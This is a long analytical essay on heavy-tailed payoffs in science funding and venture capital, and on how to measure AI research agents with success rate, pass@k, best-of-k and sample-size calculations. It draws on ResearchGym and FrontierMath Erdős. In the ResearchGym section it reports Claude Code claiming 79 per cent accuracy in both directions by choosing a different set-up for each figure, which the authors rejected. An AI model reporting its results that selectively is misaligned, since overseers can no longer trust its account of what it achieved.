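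They begin with an imaginary example in which 60 firms make two investments each and half of the 120 investments succeed. If every firm had the same 50 per cent chance, about 15 firms would have no successes, 30 would have one and 15 would have two. Suppose instead that 20 firms fall into each group. With enough firms, that pattern shows that some firms are better than others, but not which ones. If the firms' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a firm with two successes has only a 70 per cent chance of being in the top third.

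The real data are much noisier. Korteweg and Sørensen split the variance of the funds' ten-year log returns into three parts:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between firms | 0.243 | 3.5% |
| Conditions shared by a firm's overlapping funds | 0.675 | 10% |
| Everything else about the individual fund | 6.015 | 87% |

The lasting differences between firms are large, with the firm at the boundary of the top quarter expected to return about 6.6 percentage points a year more, after fees, than the firm at the boundary of the bottom quarter. But identifying the better firms from their returns takes a record of 25 or more funds, and the median firm in the data had managed one. After five funds, a firm with a top-quarter record has a 37 per cent chance of having top-quarter expected returns, compared with 25 per cent for a firm picked at random.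 After 50 funds, far more than any firm had managed, the chance is only 53 per cent.

A standard calculation explains such numbers. If returns were normally distributed and the funds did not overlap, an investor should give the average of a firm's N past funds a weight of N/(N + 27.5) and the average for all firms the remaining weight. The 27.5 is the noise variance divided by the variance between firms. The weight on the firm's own average is 15 per cent with five funds and 48 per cent with 25.

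These numbers are for funds, each of which typically holds many companies. Korteweg and Sørensen say that splitting funds into single deals would not necessarily help, because finer data on the same years do not make an average return easier to estimate. Skill is harder to detect in venture capital than in buyouts, where firms take over established companies and returns are less noisy. A buyout firm with a top-quarter record over five funds has a 47 per cent chance of having top-quarter expected returns.

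Overlap between a firm's funds can look like skill. Two funds run at the same time are exposed to the same markets and often to the same strategy, so they tend to do well or badly together. On average, this accounts for 44 per cent of the apparent link between the performance of a firm's successive funds.

Some skill remains even after such corrections. *Measuring Institutional Investors' Skill from Their Investments in Private Equity* studied the institutions that choose among these funds and found that returns varied more across institutions than they would have if the funds had been assigned at random.

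### Picking winners in advance

A funder who can't learn much from track records might instead ask experts to judge the proposals. The largest test of this comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists give each grant application a percentile score, with 0 the best. A 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha covered more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 and found that grants with better scores consistently produced more papers and citations.

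Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, the score explained about 1 per cent of the variance in citations. If one grant is picked at random from those with above-median citations and another from the rest, the better-cited grant has the better score about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17 per cent produced no citations.

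Fang and colleagues conclude that panels can separate sound proposals from flawed ones but cannot rank the sound ones. They suggest that the NIH could use panels to pick the top 20 per cent of proposals and then award grants among them at random. The same team's *Research Funding* argues for a modified lottery on these grounds.

The scores may be more useful than the 1 per cent figure suggests. In Fang and colleagues' data, each one-point rise in percentile score goes with 9.6 fewer citations, so a grant with a score of 5 gets on average 96 more citations than one with a score of 15. That is a large difference, since the median grant gets 128. The scores explain so little of the variance because citations vary widely between grants, with a standard deviation of about 600, judging by the errors in the team's predictions. When outcomes are this skewed, a score that barely helps predict how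 any one grant will do can still raise the average return across thousands of grants.

*Research Funding* reports that median productivity hardly differs between grants with high and low scores. The averages do differ, so the difference must come mainly from the most productive grants, the ones that matter to a funder looking for hits. The averages also stand out most for scores of 2 or better. Panels may therefore be able to recognise a few exceptional proposals, although neither analysis by Fang's team directly tests whether scores predict the largest successes.

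The 96-citation gap is also open to doubt. Fang and colleagues note that papers collected more citations over time while funded scores improved, which could link scores to citations even if the panels had no foresight. However, Li and Agha had found that the year of the award did not affect the relationship. Studies of funded grants also can't show how rejected proposals would have turned out, so they can't measure how well panels reject hopeless ideas.

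### Citations as a measure of attention

Most of this evidence relies on citations, which measure attention, and attention can attract more attention. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues this most strongly. It cites earlier studies of misprints in reference lists, which found that scientists copy about 80 per cent of their citations from other papers' lists. A widely cited paper appears in more lists, so more people copy the citation, whatever the paper's merits.

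*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* acknowledges that the simplest copying model cannot explain why some scientists consistently produce high-impact papers, but shows that an extended version could. The pattern behind Q therefore does not by itself prove that scientists differ in ability.

A formula that Liu and colleagues use for the growth of citations shows how strong such feedback could be. In the long run, a paper collects m(e^λ − 1) citations, where m is the typical length of a reference list and λ, the paper's "fitness", describes how strongly it attracts citations. With m = 30, a fitness of 1 gives about 52 citations, 2 gives 192 and 3 gives 573. If fitness measured scientific value, a paper with a fitness of 3 would be three times as valuable as a paper with a fitness of 1 but have eleven times the citations. Citations could thus have a much heavier tail than value. Value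 could also have the heavier tail, because a paper that founds an industry may be worth more than a million ordinary papers but cannot have a million times the citations of one.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that the inequality is only a product of copying. Scherer and Harhoff found it in financial returns, and a drug's profits depend at least partly on whether it works. Lotka found it in a historian's selection of important contributions to physics. Reputation influences markets and historians too, but it would be surprising if the same mistake explained all of these findings. The evidence that results are very unequal is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular tail exponent. The objection applies more to estimates of Q, because a researcher's fame can raise the citations of everything they write.

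### What carries over to AI agents

The value of AI agents' research is probably heavy-tailed too, because the heavy tail depends in large part on the problems. A proof of a famous conjecture or a drug for a common disease is worth a great deal whoever finds it. But human careers provide no estimate of how often an agent will reach such results.

Shockley's model also fits agents, which must complete many of the same steps. An agent that becomes 10 per cent better at each of eight steps produces 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, times as many finished results, so small gains on tests of the separate steps can accompany a large gain in output. An agent that is excellent at seven steps may produce nothing until a new version can do the eighth, and its record up to then would not predict the change.

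The biggest difference is that an evaluator can rerun an agent on the same problem with no memory of the first try, which is impossible with a scientist. For scientists, the Q model therefore has to combine the choice of problem and chance during the work into one luck term. With agents, evaluators can separate the two, as GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts on *FrontierMath Erdős* showed. Reruns also remove the limit of a human lifetime, so an agent could complete the 95 pieces of work from the earlier illustration in days, if someone pays for them and someone can judge the results.

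Shockley observed that the best researchers produced many times as much as their colleagues while earning at most about twice the salary. A laboratory therefore gained by hiring them, but there were only a few to hire. By contrast, a company that identifies the best agent can run thousands of copies of it. A small lasting advantage, of the kind that is nearly undetectable among venture capital firms, then applies to every copy, so finding it is worth much more effort.

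Copies of a model do not provide independent evidence, because they share training and therefore blind spots. A thousand runs of one model on one set of problems can give a precise estimate of its performance on those problems, but that estimate may be wrong for the next set. Human researchers differ more from each other, so it would be unusual for everyone in a field to share one blind spot.

The formula for Q does not transfer well to AI agents. It uses the logarithm of every payoff, and zero has no logarithm, so only the two successes in GPT-6 Astra's benchmark campaign could be averaged. The formula also treats ordinary papers as evidence about great ones, because it assumes that a higher Q raises the impact of all of a scientist's work in the same proportion. This may not hold for agents. If two agents had lognormal payoffs with the same median, but σ was 1 for the first and 2 for the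 second, they would have the same Q. Yet the second agent's average payoff would be 4.5 times higher, and nearly all of the difference would come from rare large hits.

A fixed version of an agent has no hot streaks and gains no confidence, money or students from a success, so in that respect its record is easier to interpret than a scientist's. But the record applies only to that version, with the tools and budget it had. Developers replace their models every few months, so by the time an agent has made enough attempts to show how good it is, its users may have switched to a successor with little record.

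## Why an average success rate can rank agents wrongly

Evaluators usually rank agents by success rate, the share of attempts that pass some test. Suppose agent A succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts, and each success is worth 1. Agent B succeeds in only 2 per cent, but each success is worth 100. Failures are worth nothing. A's success rate is thirty times B's, yet an attempt by B is worth 2.0 on average and an attempt by A only 0.6.

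### What the ranking assumes

Ranking A first because of its success rate is justified only if all successes are equally valuable, all failures are equally bad, and the user takes a typical attempt rather than the best of several. If all three hold, the agents differ only in how often they succeed, so the one that succeeds most often is worth the most.

Successes in discovery work are rarely equal in value. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) compares several systems on 40 open-ended research tasks and scores their claims on how well the evidence supports them and how valuable they are as discoveries. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of a Google DeepMind search program, scored highest on support and lowest on value. About a fifth of its 351 claims were true but worthless statements that some data were available or in the right format.

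A success rate can also combine abilities that users value differently. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), an agent succeeds only if it finds enough good candidates, such as materials, and learns to rank candidates it has not tested. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the discovery part in 5 of 18 trials and the learning part in 11. GPT-5.6 Luna passed discovery in 11 and learning in 6. Luna is the better choice for a user who wants new materials now, and Sonnet for one who wants guidance for later searches.

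Failures also differ in how much they waste. An agent that stops early and reports no result wastes little, but one that writes a plausible but wrong proof can take up days of a specialist's time.

Users don't take a typical attempt when they can make many and keep the best. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) had a model make 25,600 attempts at each problem while it trained on its own results. This cost about $500 per problem, or 2 cents per attempt. On one task, writing fast code for a graphics chip, the best program ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. Someone who only wants fast code can use that program, and the quality of the other 25,599 hardly matters to them.

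### Mean payoff and cost per hit

The mean payoff is the total value of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of attempts. It suits a user who works on many different problems and keeps every result. Over 1,000 attempts, A would produce about 600 units of value and B about 2,000. If each attempt costs 0.3 units, A nets 0.3 per attempt and B nets 1.7. If each costs 1 unit, A loses 0.4 and B gains 1.0.

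An evaluator has to count each result only once. If A's 600 successes were all proofs of the same theorem, they would be worth 1 in total. The mean payoff is also harder to estimate than a success rate, and it requires someone to value each result.

Cost per hit is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of hits. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines a version for a single problem:

cost-of-pass = expected cost of one attempt / chance that an attempt succeeds

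We divide the cost per attempt by the success chance p because an agent needs 1/p independent attempts on average to get its first success. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the cost of a success is infinite. If each attempt costs 0.3, a success costs 0.5 on average from A and 15 from B.

Cost per hit therefore favors A by a factor of thirty, just as the success rate does. It corrects for differences in running costs but still treats all successes as equal. A buyer can use it by comparing what a success costs with what it is worth. A success from A costs 0.5 and is worth 1, while a success from B costs 15 and is worth 100. If only payoffs above 10 count as hits, A has none and its cost per hit is infinite.

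### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same problem succeeds. It is useful to someone who can afford k attempts and will recognise a success. To estimate it, an evaluator runs n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the c that succeed. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use the formula

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

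where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With one success in ten attempts, half of all groups of five contain it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50 per cent. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 10 per cent and calculate 1 − 0.9⁵, which gives 41 per cent. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and the bias is downwards, whereas their formula is correct on average.

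If no attempt succeeds, the formula gives zero for every k, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the true chance may not be zero. If B had a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail 100 times in a row 13 per cent of the time.

The evaluator calculates pass@k for each problem and averages the results. This average depends on how an agent's successes are spread across problems. If agent A has a 60 per cent chance of solving each problem and agent B has a 2 per cent chance, A is ahead at every k. But if A always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@k stays at 60 per cent, while B's rises with every attempt and overtakes it at k = 46. GPT-6 Astra's record on *FrontierMath Erdős* looks more like A's in the second case, so letting it retry the same problems would probably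 add little.

The evidence that real pass@k curves cross is mixed. After reinforcement learning that rewards answers for passing an automatic check, models usually do better at k = 1 but often seem to fall behind their original versions at large k. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested nine public models with the usual limits on response length and found statistical support for only one crossing, which was no longer significant after correcting for testing nine models. With a longer limit and 1,060 new problems, the curves crossed for two small models, somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, but not for two larger ones.

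Where the curves did cross, it was because training had made the model worse on a few problems. For example, one model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts before training, and afterwards solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. Across the models, training made hard problems easier on average, but the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer on 2 to 3 per cent of the problems that the original could solve.

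The best settings for an agent also depend on k, the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For one of their models, a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for 100 attempts, because more random outputs differ more from each other. Tuning an agent for its average success rate may therefore make it less likely to succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

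### Best-of-k

Pass@k still treats every success as equal. Best-of-k, the expected payoff of the best of k attempts, does not. It suits a user who needs only one result, such as the fastest version of a program. For the two agents, if attempts are independent,

best-of-k for A = 1 × (1 − 0.4^k)

best-of-k for B = 100 × (1 − 0.98^k)

B leads at every k because its mean payoff, which is the same thing as best-of-1, is already higher. If B's successes were worth only 20, the curves would cross:

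| Attempts (k) | A | B, if a success is worth 20 | B, if a success is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 1.18 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.7 | 18 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 17 | 87 |

Agent A gains almost nothing after the third attempt, because it has probably already found a result worth 1, the most it can get, while agent B keeps gaining for hundreds of attempts. At large k, best-of-k depends mostly on how good an agent's rare best results are, so an agent with a poor average can overtake one with a good average.

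*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 800 ideas for training a small language model, and an automated system ran the experiments. Si and colleagues sorted the ideas into changes of settings and changes to the algorithm. In both categories, GPT-5's ideas had a higher average loss, a measure of prediction error, than Sonnet's. But GPT-5's best idea overall reached a loss of 3.170, while Sonnet's best reached 3.208. Each model had only one run of 800 ideas, so chance may explain the small difference between the best ideas.

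Best-of-k overstates an agent's usefulness when nobody can tell which attempt is best. After 100 attempts, B's best result is worth 87 on average, but a user who picks an attempt at random gets an average of 2.0, the same as from a single attempt. Chen and colleagues measured the difference on 164 programming problems. Their best model solved 37.7 per cent with one attempt, and 77.5 per cent with 100 attempts and a full set of tests to pick out a correct program. When they instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5 per cent, a gain only about a sixth as large.

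Evaluators can also choose the measure after seeing the results. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends fixing the unit of success before a study starts, since otherwise the best result of a long campaign can pass for a discovery. The number of attempts, k, also needs to be fixed in advance, because an agent's best result from 100 attempts usually looks better than its best from three.

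### ResearchGym

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) compares an agent's best and typical runs on real research problems. Its five tasks are based on five papers, chosen from 1,387 at leading 2025 conferences, that had all won some distinction. Each task includes the paper's data, its scoring code and the existing methods it had tried to beat, but not the paper's own method. The agent has to invent a method that beats the strongest existing one, called the baseline. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which test the method on a different data set or setting, and each task has one primary sub-task.

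The main agent, GPT-5 with a set of research tools, had three runs per task, each with 12 hours and $10 of model use. The table gives scores on the primary sub-tasks as a fraction of the withheld method's score. The baseline column comes from the paper's raw scores.

| Task | Average of 3 runs | Best of 3 runs | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
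| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Matching images with text | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Explaining predictions about time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Reusing past experience in reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The agent beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs (6.7 per cent) and completed an average of 26.5 per cent of the sub-tasks. Its best runs on the first and third tasks look close to expert level, but they scored below code the agent had at the start. On average, the agent scored lower than the unchanged baseline would have.

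The one successful run, on time series, beat the baseline by 11.5 per cent and also beat the withheld method, which had earned its paper a special mention at a major conference. The agent's method was different from the paper's. It scored 0.589 on one version of the main metric, against the paper's 0.463, but 0.525 on the other, below even the baseline's 0.573. The win was therefore partial, but still valuable for an agent with a 6.7 per cent success rate.

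A user who could score the runs could discard the bad ones. If they kept the successful run and used the baseline for the other four tasks, they would get a mean of 0.97, compared with 0.95 for the baselines alone and 0.39 for the agent's average run. Whether that gain is worth 15 runs depends on the value of a better method for explaining time series.

Much of the gap between the agent's average and best runs, 0.39 against 0.76, comes from runs that broke. On the materials-science task, two of the three runs produced no score on the primary sub-task, so the average is a third of the best. An evaluator who sees only these two figures can't tell whether an agent occasionally produces a large hit or often crashes.

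Garikaparthi and colleagues also investigated what limited the agent. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 brought no improvement. Telling the agent the main idea of the withheld method did not raise its score above the baseline either, so carrying out ideas seems to have been a bigger obstacle than finding them. Two commercial coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Opus 4.5, averaged 0.62 and 0.24. All of these models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

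One of Claude Code's results shows how choosing the best numbers can mislead. On the task of matching images with text, it reported 79 per cent accuracy both from image to text and from text to image. Each figure came from a different set-up, and each set-up scored 0.1 per cent in the other direction. Garikaparthi and colleagues rejected the result.

### Diversity of ideas

More attempts raise the best result only if the attempts differ. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs on the task of learning new classes and found that every method used the same basic approach under a different name. If 100 attempts by B all relied on one idea with a 2 per cent chance of working, the chance of a hit would be 2 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for 100 independent ideas that each had that chance.

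Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied the effect of diversity on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. They analysed 11,000 runs by agents built on six models. In each run, they looked at the first ideas the agent proposed, five at most, and noted which type of machine-learning model each idea would use. They measured diversity by the entropy of these choices:

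entropy = −Σ p_i × log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of ideas that use type i. If every idea uses the same type, the entropy is 0. If the ideas are spread evenly over four types, it is 2.

Agents with higher entropy won more medals, which MLE-bench awards for scores that would have placed high among the human entries. This could be because better models have both more varied ideas and better programming skills. To test for a causal effect, Audran-Reiss and colleagues took two agents built on the same model, DeepSeek R1, and changed their instructions to ask for similar ideas. They ran both versions ten times on 22 of the competitions. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points for one agent and 8.4 for the other.

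About half of the drop came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use the language model T5 and ran out of time. The agents with varied ideas sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to try. Diversity therefore helped largely by protecting the agents from ideas they couldn't carry out. The study is weaker evidence that diversity produces exceptional results, because it measured the share of attempts that won any medal, so a gold counted no more than a bronze. Raising the temperature didn't change that share.

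Training can reduce diversity while it raises the average. Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a model's research ideas, rewarding each idea according to its measured performance. On a task about teaching mathematics to a language model, the average accuracy rose from 25 to 34 per cent over 40 rounds, counting failed experiments as zero, but the best accuracy in each round did not clearly rise. On their other task, two simple ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. Such a loss of variety can be hard to notice. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) reports that research loops can keep making edits that look different while relying on fewer and fewer underlying mechanisms.

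*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) attributes this pattern to maximising the expected reward, which it describes as penalising variance. But maximising the mean would favour B over A, even though B's results vary far more. The scale of the reward also matters. In Si and colleagues' mathematics task, the unchanged baseline earned 0.48 and the best idea any model found by search earned 0.69. An idea equally likely to earn 0.69 or nothing has an expected reward of about 0.35, which is below the baseline, so training would discourage it. If the reward had reflected the value of a breakthrough, the same training might have encouraged it.

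Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead maximise log E[e^(βR)], where R is the reward and E is the average over attempts. This is close to maximising the mean reward when β is small, and close to maximising the best reward when β is large. If B's successes are worth 20, B has a lower mean than A, but a β of 0.1 is enough to rank B higher.

### Where success rate is the right measure

If all hits are equally valuable and all failures equally bad, ranking agents by success rate gives the same order as ranking them by mean payoff, and nobody has to put a value on each result. *FrontierMath Erdős* comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since Bloom held all its problems to the same high standard.

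Success rate also matters more when failures do harm. If A's failures are harmless and each of B's reduces value by 1.43, the two agents are worth the same, and any greater loss puts A ahead. This result depends on B's failures doing more harm than A's. If every failure by either agent does the same harm, A becomes worthless at a loss of 1.5 per failure and B only at about 2.04, so B is the better choice whenever A is worth running.

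Some users need reliability. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for the maintenance of industrial equipment, scores agents by pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because operators need consistent behaviour and retrying is impractical. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89 per cent of the tasks but all 20 times on only 11 per cent. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 per cent of its attempts and all 20 times on 47.5 per cent of the tasks. Many failed attempts ended normally after changing the company's records, so a customer might not notice the failure and try again.

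Some research tasks also require reliability. An agent that runs other people's experiments or checks their proofs is unlikely to produce a large hit, and its errors can spoil any work that relies on its results.

A user who can make only a few attempts may also prefer A. In ten attempts, B has an 82 per cent chance of producing nothing, compared with about one in 10,000 for A. B needs 35 attempts to have an even chance of at least one hit. But over 1,000 attempts on different problems, B's total value exceeds A's more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

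## How many attempts a comparison needs

The comparison of agents A and B assumed that their hit rates were known. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate hit rates from attempts, and rarer hits require more attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven track AI attempts on Erdős problems. Success rates in early 2026 were 1 to 2 per cent, with the successes clustered among the easier problems. If hits are equally valuable, an agent at 2 per cent is worth twice as much as an agent at 1 per cent, so an evaluator would want to tell them apart.

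### Waiting for the first hit

If each attempt has an independent chance p of being a hit, the chance of no hits in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. At a hit rate of 1 per cent, an evaluator needs 299 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one hit. At 2 per cent the number is 149, and at 0.1 per cent it is almost 3,000.

If an agent has no hits in n attempts, the 95 per cent upper bound on its hit rate is about 3/n. The bound is the rate p at which n failures in a row would have a 5 per cent chance, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 50 attempts without a hit, the hit rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. An evaluator who drops every agent that has no hits in 50 attempts would drop an agent with a 2 per cent hit rate 36 per cent of the time.

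### Telling two hit rates apart

Comparing two agents takes many more attempts than seeing one hit. The standard formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of attempts by each agent, and p₁ and p₂ are their true hit rates. The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5 per cent chance of declaring a difference between agents with equal hit rates. The 0.84 gives it an 80 per cent chance, called its power, of detecting the difference between p₁ and p₂.

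| True hit rates | Attempts per agent | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 | 3 and 14 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 20 and 39 |
| 30% and 60% | 40 | 12 and 24 |

The precision of a comparison between two agents depends much more on the number of hits than on the number of attempts. When hits are rare, detecting that one agent's hit rate is double the other's takes about 23 hits from the weaker agent and 46 from the stronger, however low the rates are. If both rates are ten times lower, collecting that many hits takes ten times as many attempts.

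### When hits differ in value

Comparing mean payoffs takes more attempts than comparing hit rates, because the value of each hit also varies. If c is the standard deviation of a hit's payoff divided by its mean, this variation multiplies the number of attempts needed by about 1 + c². With exponential payoffs, c is 1, and telling apart two agents with hit rates of 1 and 2 per cent takes about 4,700 attempts each. With lognormal payoffs and σ = 2, the factor is about 55, and each agent needs about 130,000 attempts. That last figure is rough, because the formula assumes that average payoffs are normally distributed, and averages of such skewed payoffs become normal very slowly as attempts increase.

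For a power law with a tail exponent α between 1 and 2, c is infinite and the formula fails. The average still converges to the true mean, but slowly. The largest of n payoffs grows roughly as n^(1/α) and contributes 1/n of its value to the average, so the error shrinks as n^−(1−1/α). Halving the error therefore takes 2^(α/(α−1)) times as many attempts.

| Payoffs | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error | Chance that a large sample's average is too low |
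|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 50% |
| α = 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 67% |
| α = 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times | 80% |
| α = 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times | 91% |

A campaign's average usually falls below the true mean because part of the mean comes from payoffs too rare to appear in most samples. A few campaigns contain an enormous payoff, which makes their average far too high. The errors cancel over many campaigns, but a funder usually sees only one. For large samples, the chance that the average is too low approaches 1/α.

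If two agents are identical and one makes 10,000 attempts while the other makes 1,000, the first will usually have the higher average payoff because it had more chances at a very large hit. Evaluators should therefore give both agents the same number of attempts. They can also count the hits above a fixed value, which avoids the slow convergence of the average payoff but ignores how far each hit exceeds that value. Fitting a model to the payoffs is another shortcut, but it also has risks.

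### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom built *FrontierMath Erdős* because the public record of AI results in mathematics has no reliable count of attempts. They cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao observed that people announce successes but not failures, and often omit the number of attempts and their cost. The research group Epoch AI released the benchmark on 1 September 2026.

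Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from 652 Erdős problems then open on his website. They cover 65 of these problems. Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures supplied the Lean statements for 50 of them, and Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. An agent succeeds by proving the conjecture or its negation. A program called Comparator then checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement from Lean's standard axioms. The agents had no internet access, but had mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers.

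Each of five models made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. It disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs that are almost bipartite (problem 74) in 15 hours and proved one about the prime factors of sums (problem 126) in 16 hours. Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable (5 and 5.1) solved none.

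GPT-6 Astra had so few hits that one decision about costs could easily have raised its score by half, from two to three. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half the real ones. The attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572. One attempt disproved a third conjecture for $405 at the real prices, and Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it was over the limit. This correction is fair to the other models but imperfect, because GPT-6 Astra paced its work by a budget display that overstated the money left.

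Requiring a Lean proof probably also lowers the hit rate. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relies on. Binder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) estimates that solving an open problem with AI cost $110 on average, and writing the solution in Lean cost $940. These estimates are highly uncertain, cover only successful solutions and leave out outliers such as the Navier–Stokes proof. If they are roughly right, some agents may have found a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it. A larger budget might then raise the hit rate more than a better model would.

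### Two successes against none

GPT-6 Astra's 2 successes in 68 attempts give a hit rate of 2.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.4 to 10 per cent. For the models with no successes, the upper bound is about 4 per cent, so the ranges overlap widely. A model with a true hit rate of 2.9 per cent would have no successes in 13 per cent of 68-attempt tests.

A direct comparison gives the same answer. Suppose GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good. Each would then be equally likely to solve a problem that only one of them solved, so the same model would solve both of two such problems half the time. A score of 2 to 0 is therefore no evidence of a difference by the usual standard. The score would have to be 6 to 0 before equally good models would produce such a one-sided result less than 5 per cent of the time. Including all five models helps a little, but if they were all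 equally good, the same model would still solve both problems one time in five.

Epoch AI explains on the benchmark's web page that the error bars show one standard error, which for GPT-6 Astra is about 2 percentage points on either side. But the usual standard error formula gives zero when there are no successes, so a model with no hits in 68 attempts would seem certain to have a hit rate of zero. The 3/n rule is a better guide in that case.

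At $300 per attempt, distinguishing a 1 per cent hit rate from a 2 per cent one would cost about $690,000 per agent, or $1.4 million for both. It would also require 2,300 problems, which is 34 times as many as the benchmark contains and more than the 1,217 Erdős problems, solved and unsolved, listed on Bloom's website.

### Repeat attempts and new problems

Running the same 68 problems 34 times would also give 2,300 attempts, but would not measure the same thing. Adamczewski and Bloom tried GPT-6 Astra repeatedly on most of the conjectures, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. The totals below include the benchmark run, and the costs are at GPT-6 Astra's real prices.

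| Problem | Successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74, nearly bipartite graphs (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, prime factors of sums (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1, sets whose subsets all have different sums (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548, trees inside graphs (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, the number of edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 |
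| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 | none |

The rows add up to 14 successes in 192 attempts, or 7.3 per cent, but ten of those successes came from two problems. Averaging the success rates of the 61 problems gives 5.2 per cent. The gap shows how extra attempts on solvable problems can inflate a pooled rate. Neither figure is comparable with the benchmark score, because the budgets were larger.

For m problems with r attempts on each, the variance of the estimated hit rate is

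p(1 − p)/(m × r) × [1 + (r − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two attempts on the same problem. If ρ is 0, a repeat attempt is as informative as an attempt on a new problem. If ρ is 1, repeats add nothing. In GPT-6 Astra's record, once one attempt has solved a problem, another attempt solves it about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a problem picked at random. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.67. The estimate is rough, since it rests on five solved problems and on attempts with different set-ups.

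With that ρ, three attempts on each of the 68 problems would give about as much information as 87 attempts on different problems, and unlimited reruns would give only about as much as 100. The 2,300 attempts in the earlier calculation therefore have to be on different problems if the evaluator wants to know how often an agent will solve a new one. Different problems can also overlap. Three of the 68 conjectures propose different answers to one question, so at most one of them can be true. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Bloom thinks a single insight could possibly settle all seven, though that would be surprising.

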